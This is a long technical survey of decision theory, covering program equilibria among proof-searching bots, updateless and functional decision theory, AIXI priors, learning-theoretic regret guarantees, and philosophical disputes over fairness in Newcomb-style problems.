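A program that provably cooperates with DefectBot, and defects against TrollBot, gets the highest payoff in the game from TrollBot but the lowest from DefectBot. A program that defects against DefectBot does as well as possible against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it. No program can therefore do best against both opponents. The argument assumes only that PA proves no falsehoods, so it applies to programs of every kind.

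Arbital leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It does if and only if PA proves that TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates with itself. The condition is therefore □□⊥, which is false, so two TrollBots defect against each other.

Opponents like TrollBot can also reverse the ranking of two sensible programs. Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot cannot hold against all opponents. Suppose an opponent cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves this for FairBot but not for PrudentBot, so the opponent and FairBot cooperate with each other, while the opponent and PrudentBot both defect.

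In LaVictoire's two worlds, an obstacle arises without any third party. One opponent is FairBot, and the other cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects. No modal program can get both to cooperate, because at level 0 it must make the same move against each. Barasz and colleagues compare such obstacles to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning on games between Turing machines that read each other's code.

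### Equilibria in place of a best program

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than a program that is best against every opponent. A pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program. Research on such pairs goes back to the 1980s, when several authors described a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium in which both cooperate, but an extra space in one program would make both defect.

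FairBot and PrudentBot form a more robust equilibrium. According to *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, it is also a strong one, meaning the two players could not both gain by changing their programs together. According to the post, some other games between modal programs have no strong equilibrium, or even a Pareto-optimal one, where no player can do better without another doing worse.

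Later work studies programs that run each other instead of searching for proofs. In Filan's 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld discusses two papers on such programs, one written with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer. The aim is cooperation that does not depend on how the opponent's code is written. Oesterheld says researchers share an intuitive idea of this robustness but usually leave it out of their definition of an equilibrium, which a game theorist at the second paper's poster found strange.

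A natural proposal is that a program should respond only to its opponent's behaviour, but Filan objects that this is hard to define. For example, a CliqueBot written as "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and one written as "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate" express the same idea but behave differently, because each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other's. Filan suggests calling a program impartial if it treats any two programs the same whenever they act the same towards impartial programs. This definition is circular unless it starts from some simple program that counts as impartial. Oesterheld replies that the second paper uses a related recursive definition for programs that work by simulation.

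Filan also took part in a tournament in which each entrant could submit up to three short JavaScript programs. Filan realised afterwards that the best entry would have been one program meant to win and two helpers that cooperate with it and defect against everybody else's programs.

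## Other theorems that compare decision procedures over a class of problems

An optimality theorem must specify its problems, rivals and measure of success in advance, whereas a tournament ranks programs by their scores against whichever opponents enter. The first modal theorem applies to one fair problem at a time and uses only the rank of the outcome. Other theorems evaluate performance across many problems together, or over a long series of problems faced by one agent.

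| Claim | Problems | Rivals | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modal theorem | each fair problem separately | every agent | rank of the outcome |
| Best policy under a prior | all worlds in the prior together | every policy | average utility, weighted by the prior |
| Pareto optimality | every environment in a class | every policy | reward in each environment separately |
| Long-run guarantee | an endless series of decisions | options or models with a guaranteed reward | average reward in the limit |

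### The best policy under a fixed prior

In its usual form, updateless decision theory ranks policies by their average result over possible worlds. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, meaning its probability before the agent has observed anything, and let u(w, π) be the utility of policy π in that world. UDT chooses a policy π* with the highest average, so for every policy π

Σ P(w)·u(w, π*) ≥ Σ P(w)·u(w, π)

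If there are finitely many policies, a best one exists. The inequality needs no further proof, because it only restates how UDT chooses.

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses, because paying then gains it nothing. UDT pays even after seeing tails, because before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of ½·$10,000 − ½·$100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero.

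The recommendation depends on the prior. Refusing would be the best policy if heads had a prior probability below 1/101. It would also be best if the prior assigned a probability of one in a million to a being that rewards agents with $5 billion for refusing Omega. An agent that updates on tails assigns heads probability zero, and its policy is the best one under these new probabilities. The inequality therefore favours UDT over this agent only for someone who already accepts the original prior as the standard.

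Evil problems cause no trouble for the fixed-prior theorem, because u(w, π) must be defined for every policy before the best one is chosen. If a world rewards departing from some fixed policy, another policy does better there, and the average reflects this. A world that rewards departing from whatever policy is best has no consistent description, because if action 1 were best, action 2 would yield more utility. Modal agents can face a problem of this kind because they only search for proofs and may fail to find the best action. The theorem assumes the agent always finds it. It also allows very bad results in worlds with little weight, whereas modal UDT with a suitable axiom gets the best outcome on every fair problem the axiom covers.

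### Should the prior stay fixed?

Demski illustrates a drawback of a fixed prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose the coin came up tails and the agent paid. A week later Omega asks for money again, explaining that it is still using last week's toss. The agent's prior still gives each side a probability of one half, so it does the same calculation and pays again. If Omega comes back every week, the agent pays every week for the sake of a result it knows did not occur. According to the wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, UDT works well if the prior gives the problem at hand a high probability, but in some senses it does not learn.

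In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a compromise for agents that have not thought of every possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it specifies a new prior that includes it and reconsiders its plans under that prior. They were concerned that early AI systems might commit to a policy under competitive pressure, before thinking of something that would have changed the commitment. This revision differs from updating on evidence. An agent that has always known the coin could land tails learns of no new possibility when it does, so it still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging.

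A reader of the proposal noted that ordinary updating would give up some of the benefits of being updateless and make the agent easier to exploit, and wondered whether revising the prior avoids these problems. In the comments under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a co-author gives a second reason to revise the prior, which is that philosophical reflection may change how an agent thinks priors should be chosen. Revision would then let the agent adopt an objective prior, if one exists. A participant also knew of no "tiling theorem" for UDT, a proof that a UDT agent would choose to pass on its own decision procedure to its successors. Demski's *Geometric UDT* continued the debate in November 2025, and a further comment appeared under the older post in December.

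The inequality cannot settle this debate because it holds under the original prior for the agent that pays every week, and under the revised prior for an agent that stops paying after a revision.

### Almost any policy is nearly best under some prior

One candidate for an objective prior covers every computable environment. AIXI, an ideal learning agent defined by Marcus Hutter, uses such a prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less. The prior depends on the programming language used to measure how simple an environment is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can determine almost everything AIXI does.

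Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any computable policy π. It gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward after the first deviation. While the agent follows π, its observations never count against this environment, so it never learns that it could deviate without losing all future reward. If this environment has probability 1/(1+ε), the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1+ε), which is below ε. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. For example, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although guessing at random would do better.

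For every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a prior under which that policy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score. There is also a prior under which AIXI, still acting on its original prior, scores almost nothing while some other policies score almost 1. This second prior gives nearly all its weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards every other first action. This is an evil problem in which the world does not have to simulate the agent. A computable environment could not simulate AIXI, which is not computable, but the environment's designer can write in the one action to punish.

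### Pareto optimality

One can avoid choosing weights by comparing policies in each environment separately. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy gets at least as much expected reward in every environment of the class and more in at least one. An evil problem does not refute Pareto optimality, since a Pareto-optimal policy may get less than another policy in one environment as long as it gets more than that policy in some other environment.

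In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that a policy with the highest average reward under a prior is Pareto optimal if the prior gives every environment positive weight. A policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in some would have a higher average, which is impossible. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

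Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that another policy does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach, at a time when future rewards still have weight. A "buddy environment" reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes, and 0 otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it does not Pareto dominate π. The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its definition needs only a finite history and one action.

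The theorem makes Pareto optimality useless as a recommendation in this class, since even a policy of always doing the worst thing has it. The property is not trivial for modal decision theories on fair problems, however. With two actions, compare the theory that always takes action 1 with a theory that takes action 2 exactly if PA proves that doing so brings the best outcome:

A₂ ↔ □(A₂ → U₁)

If the second theory takes action 1, it gets the same outcome as the constant theory, which always takes action 1, because the problem is fair. If it takes action 2, it gets the best outcome, because PA has proved that action 2 leads to it. The second theory is therefore never worse than the constant theory, and it is better on the problem P₁(a) = a₂, so the constant theory is not Pareto optimal over fair modal problems. Leike and Hutter's proof does not carry over to modal theories. It relies on a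 buddy environment, which can show two policies the same history and then reward one and not the other. A modal theory receives the whole world, including the payoffs, before it chooses, so changing the payoffs can also change its action.

### Promises that survive testing

In long-run theorems, the agent learns from repeated decisions instead of being given the problem in advance. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which is much like an evil problem. Option a₀ is worth ½ for certain. Option a₁ is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can know the value of both options and take the better one, because it would have to take a₁ exactly when it takes a₀.

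Their theory drops the requirement that the agent knows these values, and judges it only by the rewards it actually receives. In every round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the limit, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
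- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. On these tests, the running total of rewards minus promises must sink without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

The main guarantee covers agents that consider every hypothesis computable within a given time limit, which may grow from round to round. Suppose that in each round t, a program within this limit can calculate a number Lₜ and identify an option whose reward is at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ.

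The proof uses the hypothesis that always recommends this option and promises Lₜ. This hypothesis never breaks a promise, so the agent may reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates are at least Lₜ from some round on. The first condition requires the agent's average reward to be at least its average estimate in the long run.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a₀ guarantees ½, so the agent learns to take it in nearly every round and gets ½ on average. A hypothesis that promises 1 for a₁ fails every test, because a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The theory does not count the missed payoff of 1 as a failure, because it assigns no reward to an option the agent did not take. By the same theorem, the agent learns to take only the sealed box in Newcomb's problem.

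The guarantee resembles Fallenstein's theorem that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival whose action and outcome it can prove. The theorem here uses repeated tests instead of a proof, but it guarantees nothing about any finite number of decisions, and the agent considers only the current round's reward.

The diagonal argument also shows that the agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses. Suppose that it could run within the same time limit. A hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. If the agent has an alternative and estimates less than 1 infinitely often, it rejects this hypothesis infinitely often but never tests it. Slightly more time is enough, and Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money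 it has. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner receives the reward. Hypotheses also receive small regular allowances, so one that has lost its money eventually gets another test.

The guarantee only partly determines how two such agents play a game. Each gets at least the amount it could secure by a fixed move against the worst reply. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this amount, some pair of such agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these patterns include mutual cooperation, but the criterion does not ensure it.

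### Regret against a guaranteed reward

Learning theorists usually measure an agent's *regret*, the difference between its reward and some standard. If the standard is the better option in each round, a deterministic agent has a regret of ½ in every round of the Simplified Adversarial Offer, whichever option it takes. Randomising can remove this regret in the long run if the environment cannot predict the random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on that.

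They also show that minimising this kind of regret can mean minimising reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets ¼ + p/2 if it one-boxes, and p/4 more if it two-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes gets ¾ and has a regret of ¼, because two-boxing would have given it 1. An agent that always two-boxes gets only ¼ but has no regret. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to policies whose actions are all optimal given the policy itself, which rules out one-boxing in this example.

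Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a different standard. Their models assign to each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the environment may choose any distribution in the set, even with the aim of harming the agent. Let f(a) be the expected reward of action a in the worst case the model allows. The regret after T rounds is

T · maxₐ f(a) − (the agent's expected total reward)

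in whichever environment consistent with the model makes this difference largest. The agent thus has to match only the highest reward that the model guarantees.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer fits this framework if a₁ can yield either 0 or 1 in the model. The worst case for a₁ is then 0, so the highest guaranteed reward is the ½ from a₀, and an agent that always takes a₀ has no regret. As with inductive rationality, the agent does not have to match a reward that becomes unavailable when it tries to get it.

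One of their bounds covers tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which the environment may choose adversarially after each action. Over T episodes, total regret grows no faster than H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, so regret per episode tends to zero. The best earlier bound grew like H²·∛(SAT²), which is worse when T is large. The algorithm is not efficient, and it remains open whether an efficient one can also achieve regret proportional to √T. The guarantee assumes that one of the agent's models is true of its environment, and it can be weak if the true model guarantees little.

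Long-run guarantees of this kind also fail if one mistake can be irreversible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two environments in which the first move leads permanently to heaven or hell, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. No policy has low regret in both. One can instead compare the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent whose average shortfall by this measure tends to zero in every computable environment. They doubt that this is a good criterion, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where no policy could do better.

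### Learning to deal with a predictor

Appel and Kosoy allow a whole policy for an episode to count as a single action, so a predictor that responds to the chosen policy fits their framework directly. An agent that chooses its actions one at a time is harder to model, because it may never show what it would have done in situations that do not arise. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* handles this case within infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory that includes Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

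In this model, each episode starts with a prediction of the agent's policy, which may be any policy. If the agent acts against the prediction, that course of events is a contradiction, and its probability is left out of the calculation. The agent judges each policy by its expected loss under the worst prediction.

In counterfactual mugging, let the loss be 0 for receiving $10,000, 1 for losing $100, and about 0.99 for no change. If the agent pays and Omega predicts this, the expected loss is 0.5. If the agent pays but Omega predicts a refusal, the expected loss is about 0.495, all of it from heads, where the agent receives nothing. On tails, the payment contradicts the prediction and contributes no loss. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, which occurs when Omega predicts the refusal, so the agent pays.

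The theorem requires *pseudocausality*, which means that there is an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories all agree with π* is also optimal. If a problem with episodes of fixed length satisfies this condition, the lowest loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the problem as the agent gives more and more weight to later episodes. Policies that are optimal in the model in this limit are also optimal in the problem.

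The condition fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the million-dollar box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the full box. But if the predictor predicts that the agent would take both, the million-dollar box is empty in every episode, so the agent never gets a chance to contradict the prediction. In the worst case, an agent that would take only the full box therefore does no better than one that would take both. Modal UDT avoids this problem if its actions are whole policies, because it can prove what each policy leads to without observing it.

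The result holds again if the predictor is slightly noisy, so that it fills the box with probability ε even for an agent that would take both. An agent that takes only the full box will then eventually contradict the false prediction, and the probability that it has not done so after n episodes is (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and 500 episodes, this is less than 1%. The failure without noise is also arguably acceptable, because to succeed the agent would have to follow its best policy after an observation that its own assumptions rule out.

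*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent of this type on the ordinary Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability (2α−1)p + (1−α). At α = ½ the prediction is a coin toss, and at α = 1 it follows the agent's policy. The agent consistently found the best policy across this range.

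## Disputes over fairness and over judging agents by their winnings

Optimality theorems compare agents by what they get, and philosophers have argued about such comparisons for decades. The usual argument for preferring one decision procedure to another has three premises:

1. A good procedure wins, meaning that agents who follow it get good outcomes.
2. To find out which of two procedures wins, one puts a follower of each in the same problem.
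3. Only fair problems count, in which the outcome responds to what an agent does or would do, and not to how it decides.

If the premises hold, a procedure that gets at least as much as its rivals on every fair problem is at least as good as they are. Under the modal definitions, agents face the same problem if they go into the same slot, and a problem is fair if agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

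Critics have attacked every premise, most recently in disputes about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless decision theory. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would bring the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends it.

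### How much may a fair problem respond to?

The modal theorems require extensionality, a strict condition under which the outcome depends only on the agent's action. Yudkowsky's earlier account of timeless decision theory also lets the outcome of a fair test depend on what a predictor expects the agent to do, but not on what the agent is. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They concede that no theory wins everywhere, since a mind reader could pay only the followers of some rival theory. But they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and they hope that one theory can match or beat all others on fair problems once someone defines fairness properly.

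The strict and wide notions of fairness disagree about some problems that involve predictions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it makes no difference to Newcomb's predictor how or why you take only the sealed box, so long as you do it predictably. If the predictor searches for proofs, doing it predictably adds the condition □a₁, that PA proves you take one box. Extensionality, the strict notion, excludes a problem that pays one-boxers differently depending on whether this condition holds. The wide notion seems to admit it, because the predictor responds only to its own prediction.

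LaVictoire's two worlds respond only to a prediction, and no modal decision theory wins in both, although in each world some constant agent wins. The wider notion of fairness admits such problems, so under it no modal theory is best on all fair problems, and one can show this without designing a problem against any particular theory. A defender could also require the predictor to be accurate, but its accuracy about an agent depends partly on how that agent decides.

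Fairness also has to cover what an agent would do in situations that do not arise. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an agent may find the box meant for the larger prize empty because of what it would have done if that box had been full. Extensionality can accommodate this if each "action" is a whole policy.

The hardest case for Yudkowsky and Soares is a version of the evil problem, which they discuss in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. The outcome depends only on the player's action, so the problem seems to meet their informal definition of fairness, yet they call it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would rather compare her result with Carl's when he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They do not know how to find the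 matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

Fallenstein's template for evil problems supplies a match in one case, because it has one slot for the player and another for the simulated agent. Putting each player into both slots gives every player the second-best outcome. But the finished problem does not show where the second slot was. For example, the evil problem for the toy decision theory is the consistency problem, which looks like an ordinary question about arithmetic. If it is unfair to the toy theory, the unfairness lies in how someone arrived at the problem, and no condition on the finished formulas can detect that.

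### Is Newcomb's problem unfair?

Many causal decision theorists think that even Newcomb's problem should not count as a fair test. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), and to David Lewis (1981), the view that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. The sealed box is already full or empty when the player chooses, so the payoff depends partly on something the player can no longer affect. The predictor filled the box only if it detected a disposition to take that box alone, which these theorists consider irrational.

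Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds to an agent's choice, not its method of choosing. Even if an agent can't choose which procedure it runs, it does choose which action it outputs, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. They agree that some problems reward bad theories, but argue that critics can explain a theory's success this way only if they have independent evidence against the theory. Without that evidence, critics who raise this objection to a new theory are assuming that the theory is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

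The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. That version counted a problem as fair only if the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior" in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz replies that each side can read "depends" in its own way. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what one would expect on learning of it, will read it as evidential dependence, and by that standard their theory often does better than FDT. Causal theorists will point to the contents of the sealed box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz grants that FDT agents do better in many fair problems on some reading of "depends", but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

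Schwarz sharpened the objection in a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look as usual, but a demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if the player would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everybody should now take both. Players who would have taken one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between this demon and the one in the original problem, since each favours players with a particular disposition.

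Extensionality distinguishes Newcomb's problem from Newcomb's Revenge. Players who make the same choice in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor get the same amount, whereas two players who both take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge can end up a million dollars apart. The modal definitions cannot express Newcomb's Revenge, because the slot contains only the agent's actions in the problem it faces. Schwarz's analogy is therefore incomplete. But a causal theorist can accept the distinction and still deny that it matters, since extensionality does not depend on whether the agent could have changed what was in the box.

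### "Why ain't you rich?"

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time. Players who take only the sealed box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000. One-boxers can then ask causal decision theorists, "If you are so rational, why ain't you rich?"

The best-known reply, from Lewis and James Joyce, is that the one-boxers were offered better options. A typical one-boxer faces a full sealed box and can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. A typical two-boxer faces an empty one and can have nothing or $1,000. The one-boxer takes the smaller amount on offer and the two-boxer takes the larger, so on this view the two-boxer chose better and is poorer only because the offer was worse.

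On this reply, the figures are right, but the two players did not face the same problem. In the modal setting, replacing the agent also changes what is in the sealed box. Lewis and Joyce would compare only players who face the same contents, and among them two-boxers always win $1,000 more than one-boxers.

As Yudkowsky and Soares present it, the case for two-boxing also relies on an analogy with the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Taking only the sealed box cannot fill it, just as refusing to smoke cannot remove the lesion. They reply that a causal agent able to make binding promises would treat the two cases differently by its own standard. Before the prediction, it would gladly promise to take one box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the sealed box, but it would never promise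 not to smoke.

The counterargument weakens the analogy but does not show that taking one box is rational once the predictor has gone. Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent might bind itself in advance. Its later self would then take one box without deciding anything, like an automaton carrying out a plan. On this view, the rich players are rich because they have a profitable disposition. Those who take both boxes lack it, which explains why they aren't rich but does not count against their choice.

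### A problem that offers everybody the same boxes

The reply about better options works only if the options differ between agents, and Skalse constructed a problem in which they are the same. For any decision theory XDT, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $2,000 if XDT does not permit taking it and nothing otherwise. The player knows this rule and may take either box, but not both.

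If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while a player who does the opposite gets $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while a player who does the opposite gets $1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, so a player who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT and better than some.

In the last case, a follower of XDT who happens to take the transparent box does as well as anyone. (Skalse says this follower takes the opaque box and finds $2,000, but that must be a slip, since the opaque box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.) As with evil problems, adding a special instruction to XDT for this case only produces a new theory with its own problem. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior probabilities, the rule for filling the box can refer to those too.

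Whoever fills the boxes only has to calculate what XDT permits, without knowing anything about the player. The contents and the causal consequences of each choice are the same for every player, so a causal theorist cannot answer that the richer player had better options. The objection that people cannot be predicted accurately also fails, because a player who can use XDT can also calculate its advice.

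Skalse considers a different defence, that a follower of XDT and a follower of a rival theory do not face the same problem even in front of the same boxes. He distinguishes three senses of sameness:

- Two situations are *physically* equivalent if they have the same states and available actions, with the same consequences and utilities.
- They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents have made the same observations.
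- They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

An agent that knows it follows XDT can treat its own choice as evidence about what XDT permits, and so about what is in the opaque box, but an agent that follows the rival theory cannot. The two agents are therefore in different epistemic states. If agents face the same problem only when they are in the same epistemic state, Skalse's problem does not show that one theory beats another on the same problem.

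This defence also weakens the "Why ain't you rich?" argument for one-boxing. If two players in Newcomb's problem know their own theories, the one-boxer can predict its choice and infer that the sealed box is full, while the two-boxer can infer that it is empty. They are then not in the same problem either, so the argument compares players in different situations.

| Do the two players have the same… | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's problem |
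|---|---|---|
| money in the boxes? | no | yes |
| observations? | yes | yes |
| beliefs, if each knows its own theory? | no | no |

Lewis's and Joyce's arguments require the first row to matter, which protects causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem but not in Skalse's. If differences in belief matter, every theory is protected in both problems. Anyone who compares winnings on the basis of observations alone can use the argument against two-boxers, but must also accept that Skalse's schema defeats every theory.

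Another response is that XDT is right to take the transparent box even though another player gets more. If XDT recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so $1,000 is the most they can get. This judges XDT by a logical counterfactual, in which the same theory recommends a different choice. Skalse finds the response plausible but incomplete. A rival player who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 has presumably not made a mistake, so which choice is rational would depend on which theory the player follows. He suspects that this amounts to saying that the two players face different problems after all.

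### Losing money that one could keep

If every theory loses to some rival on some fair problem, beating all rivals may be the wrong test. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose a more modest test: an agent should not voluntarily lose money, meaning that it should not take a loss it could have avoided by walking away. Neither Newcomb's problem nor Skalse's involves such a loss. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent expects the sealed box to be empty, so it would never pay more than $1,000 to play, and in Skalse's problem nobody has to pay anything.

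In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore contains money with a probability of only 25%, and the average result is

0.25 · $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A causal agent buys anyway. The seller has left at most one box empty, so the probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and at least one box has a probability of ½ or more. Because the agent's choice cannot change the contents, the agent expects to gain at least ½ · $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. After buying it, the agent takes its own choice into account and regrets the purchase.

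A defender could object that the loss is only expected, and that the two sides disagree about the right way to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 not to make the offer, but cannot commit to refusing it on Tuesday. A causal agent foresees that it would buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It therefore loses money for certain, although refusing on both days would have cost nothing.

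The seller does not need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in each box that she expects the buyer to leave. The causal agent still values one of the boxes at least $0.20 above its price, and the seller makes $0.04 per sale on average. A buyer could avoid this expected loss by using an unpredictable coin to choose a box. But if the seller can see the coin toss, she can empty both boxes whenever the buyer tosses, which gives a causal agent a causal reason not to toss.

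The standard is weaker than the one in the modal theorems, since an agent that refuses every offer meets it. Whether an agent meets it also depends on when one starts counting gains and losses. An updateless agent that pays in counterfactual mugging voluntarily loses money if one starts counting after the coin toss, but its policy is profitable on average if one starts before the toss. The causal agent that pays on Monday cannot be defended this way, because it ends up poorer whatever happens.

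### When to start counting

Much of Schwarz's case against FDT is about this choice of starting point. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of the earlier blackmail example, in which the victim can pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000 every time. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. But among people who have received a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000.

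Schwarz says that refusing at this point is insane, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. In January 2019 a commenter argued that with a perfect predictor, the cases where FDT does worse are logically impossible. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors, and conceded that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is better to test how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however these came about. Selfish causal agents usually win by that test, but he added that he could not prove that his test was better.

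In his example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. FDT therefore advises him to have children, while a causal agent with the same father has none and lives happily. This example does not depend on letters that have already arrived.

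Formally, this resembles drnickbone's problem in which the predictor simulates the same TDT agent for every player. The father's theory is fixed and the outcome depends only on what the son does, so the problem is fair by the strict definition, and FDT loses. If changing the son's theory also changes the father's, FDT no longer does worse, because a causal agent's father would probably have had no children.

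Schwarz also objects that FDT relies on impossible suppositions. A mathematical function's output is a mathematical fact, and anything follows from a false mathematical statement. So if FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that the sealed box is both empty and full. He adds that distinguishing between truth and provability will not help. It does help modal UDT, because the chicken rule implicit in its search keeps spurious proofs from doing harm. But this protects only modal UDT's own decisions, and does not supply the general account of impossible suppositions that FDT needs.

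Finally, Schwarz doubts that the blackmail cases require a new decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory will also refuse to pay if it is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer, and blackmailers will leave it alone. Pride changes the agent's preferences without changing its decision theory.

### The exchange of 2026

In the first half of 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the attack in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. By 8 July, at least three more essays on the dispute had appeared.

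The attack emphasizes an example from Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which had accused the theory of recommending options that are certainly worse than others. A player must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected the player to choose right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and has left a note saying that the bomb is in the left box. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because a policy of choosing left almost always means that there is no bomb. Before the prediction, paying $100 would be the better policy only for someone who valued their life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

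Bentham's Bulldog then disputes the claim that FDT gets more utility. The essay argues that each theory does best by its own measure, whether that is what the act causes, what it indicates or what the algorithm's output brings about, so this success doesn't show that it is the better theory. It also argues that if the measure is average wealth, evidential agents win in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and are therefore healthier on average. This second argument works only if following evidential decision theory is itself a sign of not having the lesion. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, evidential agents get cancer just as often and also miss the pleasure of smoking.

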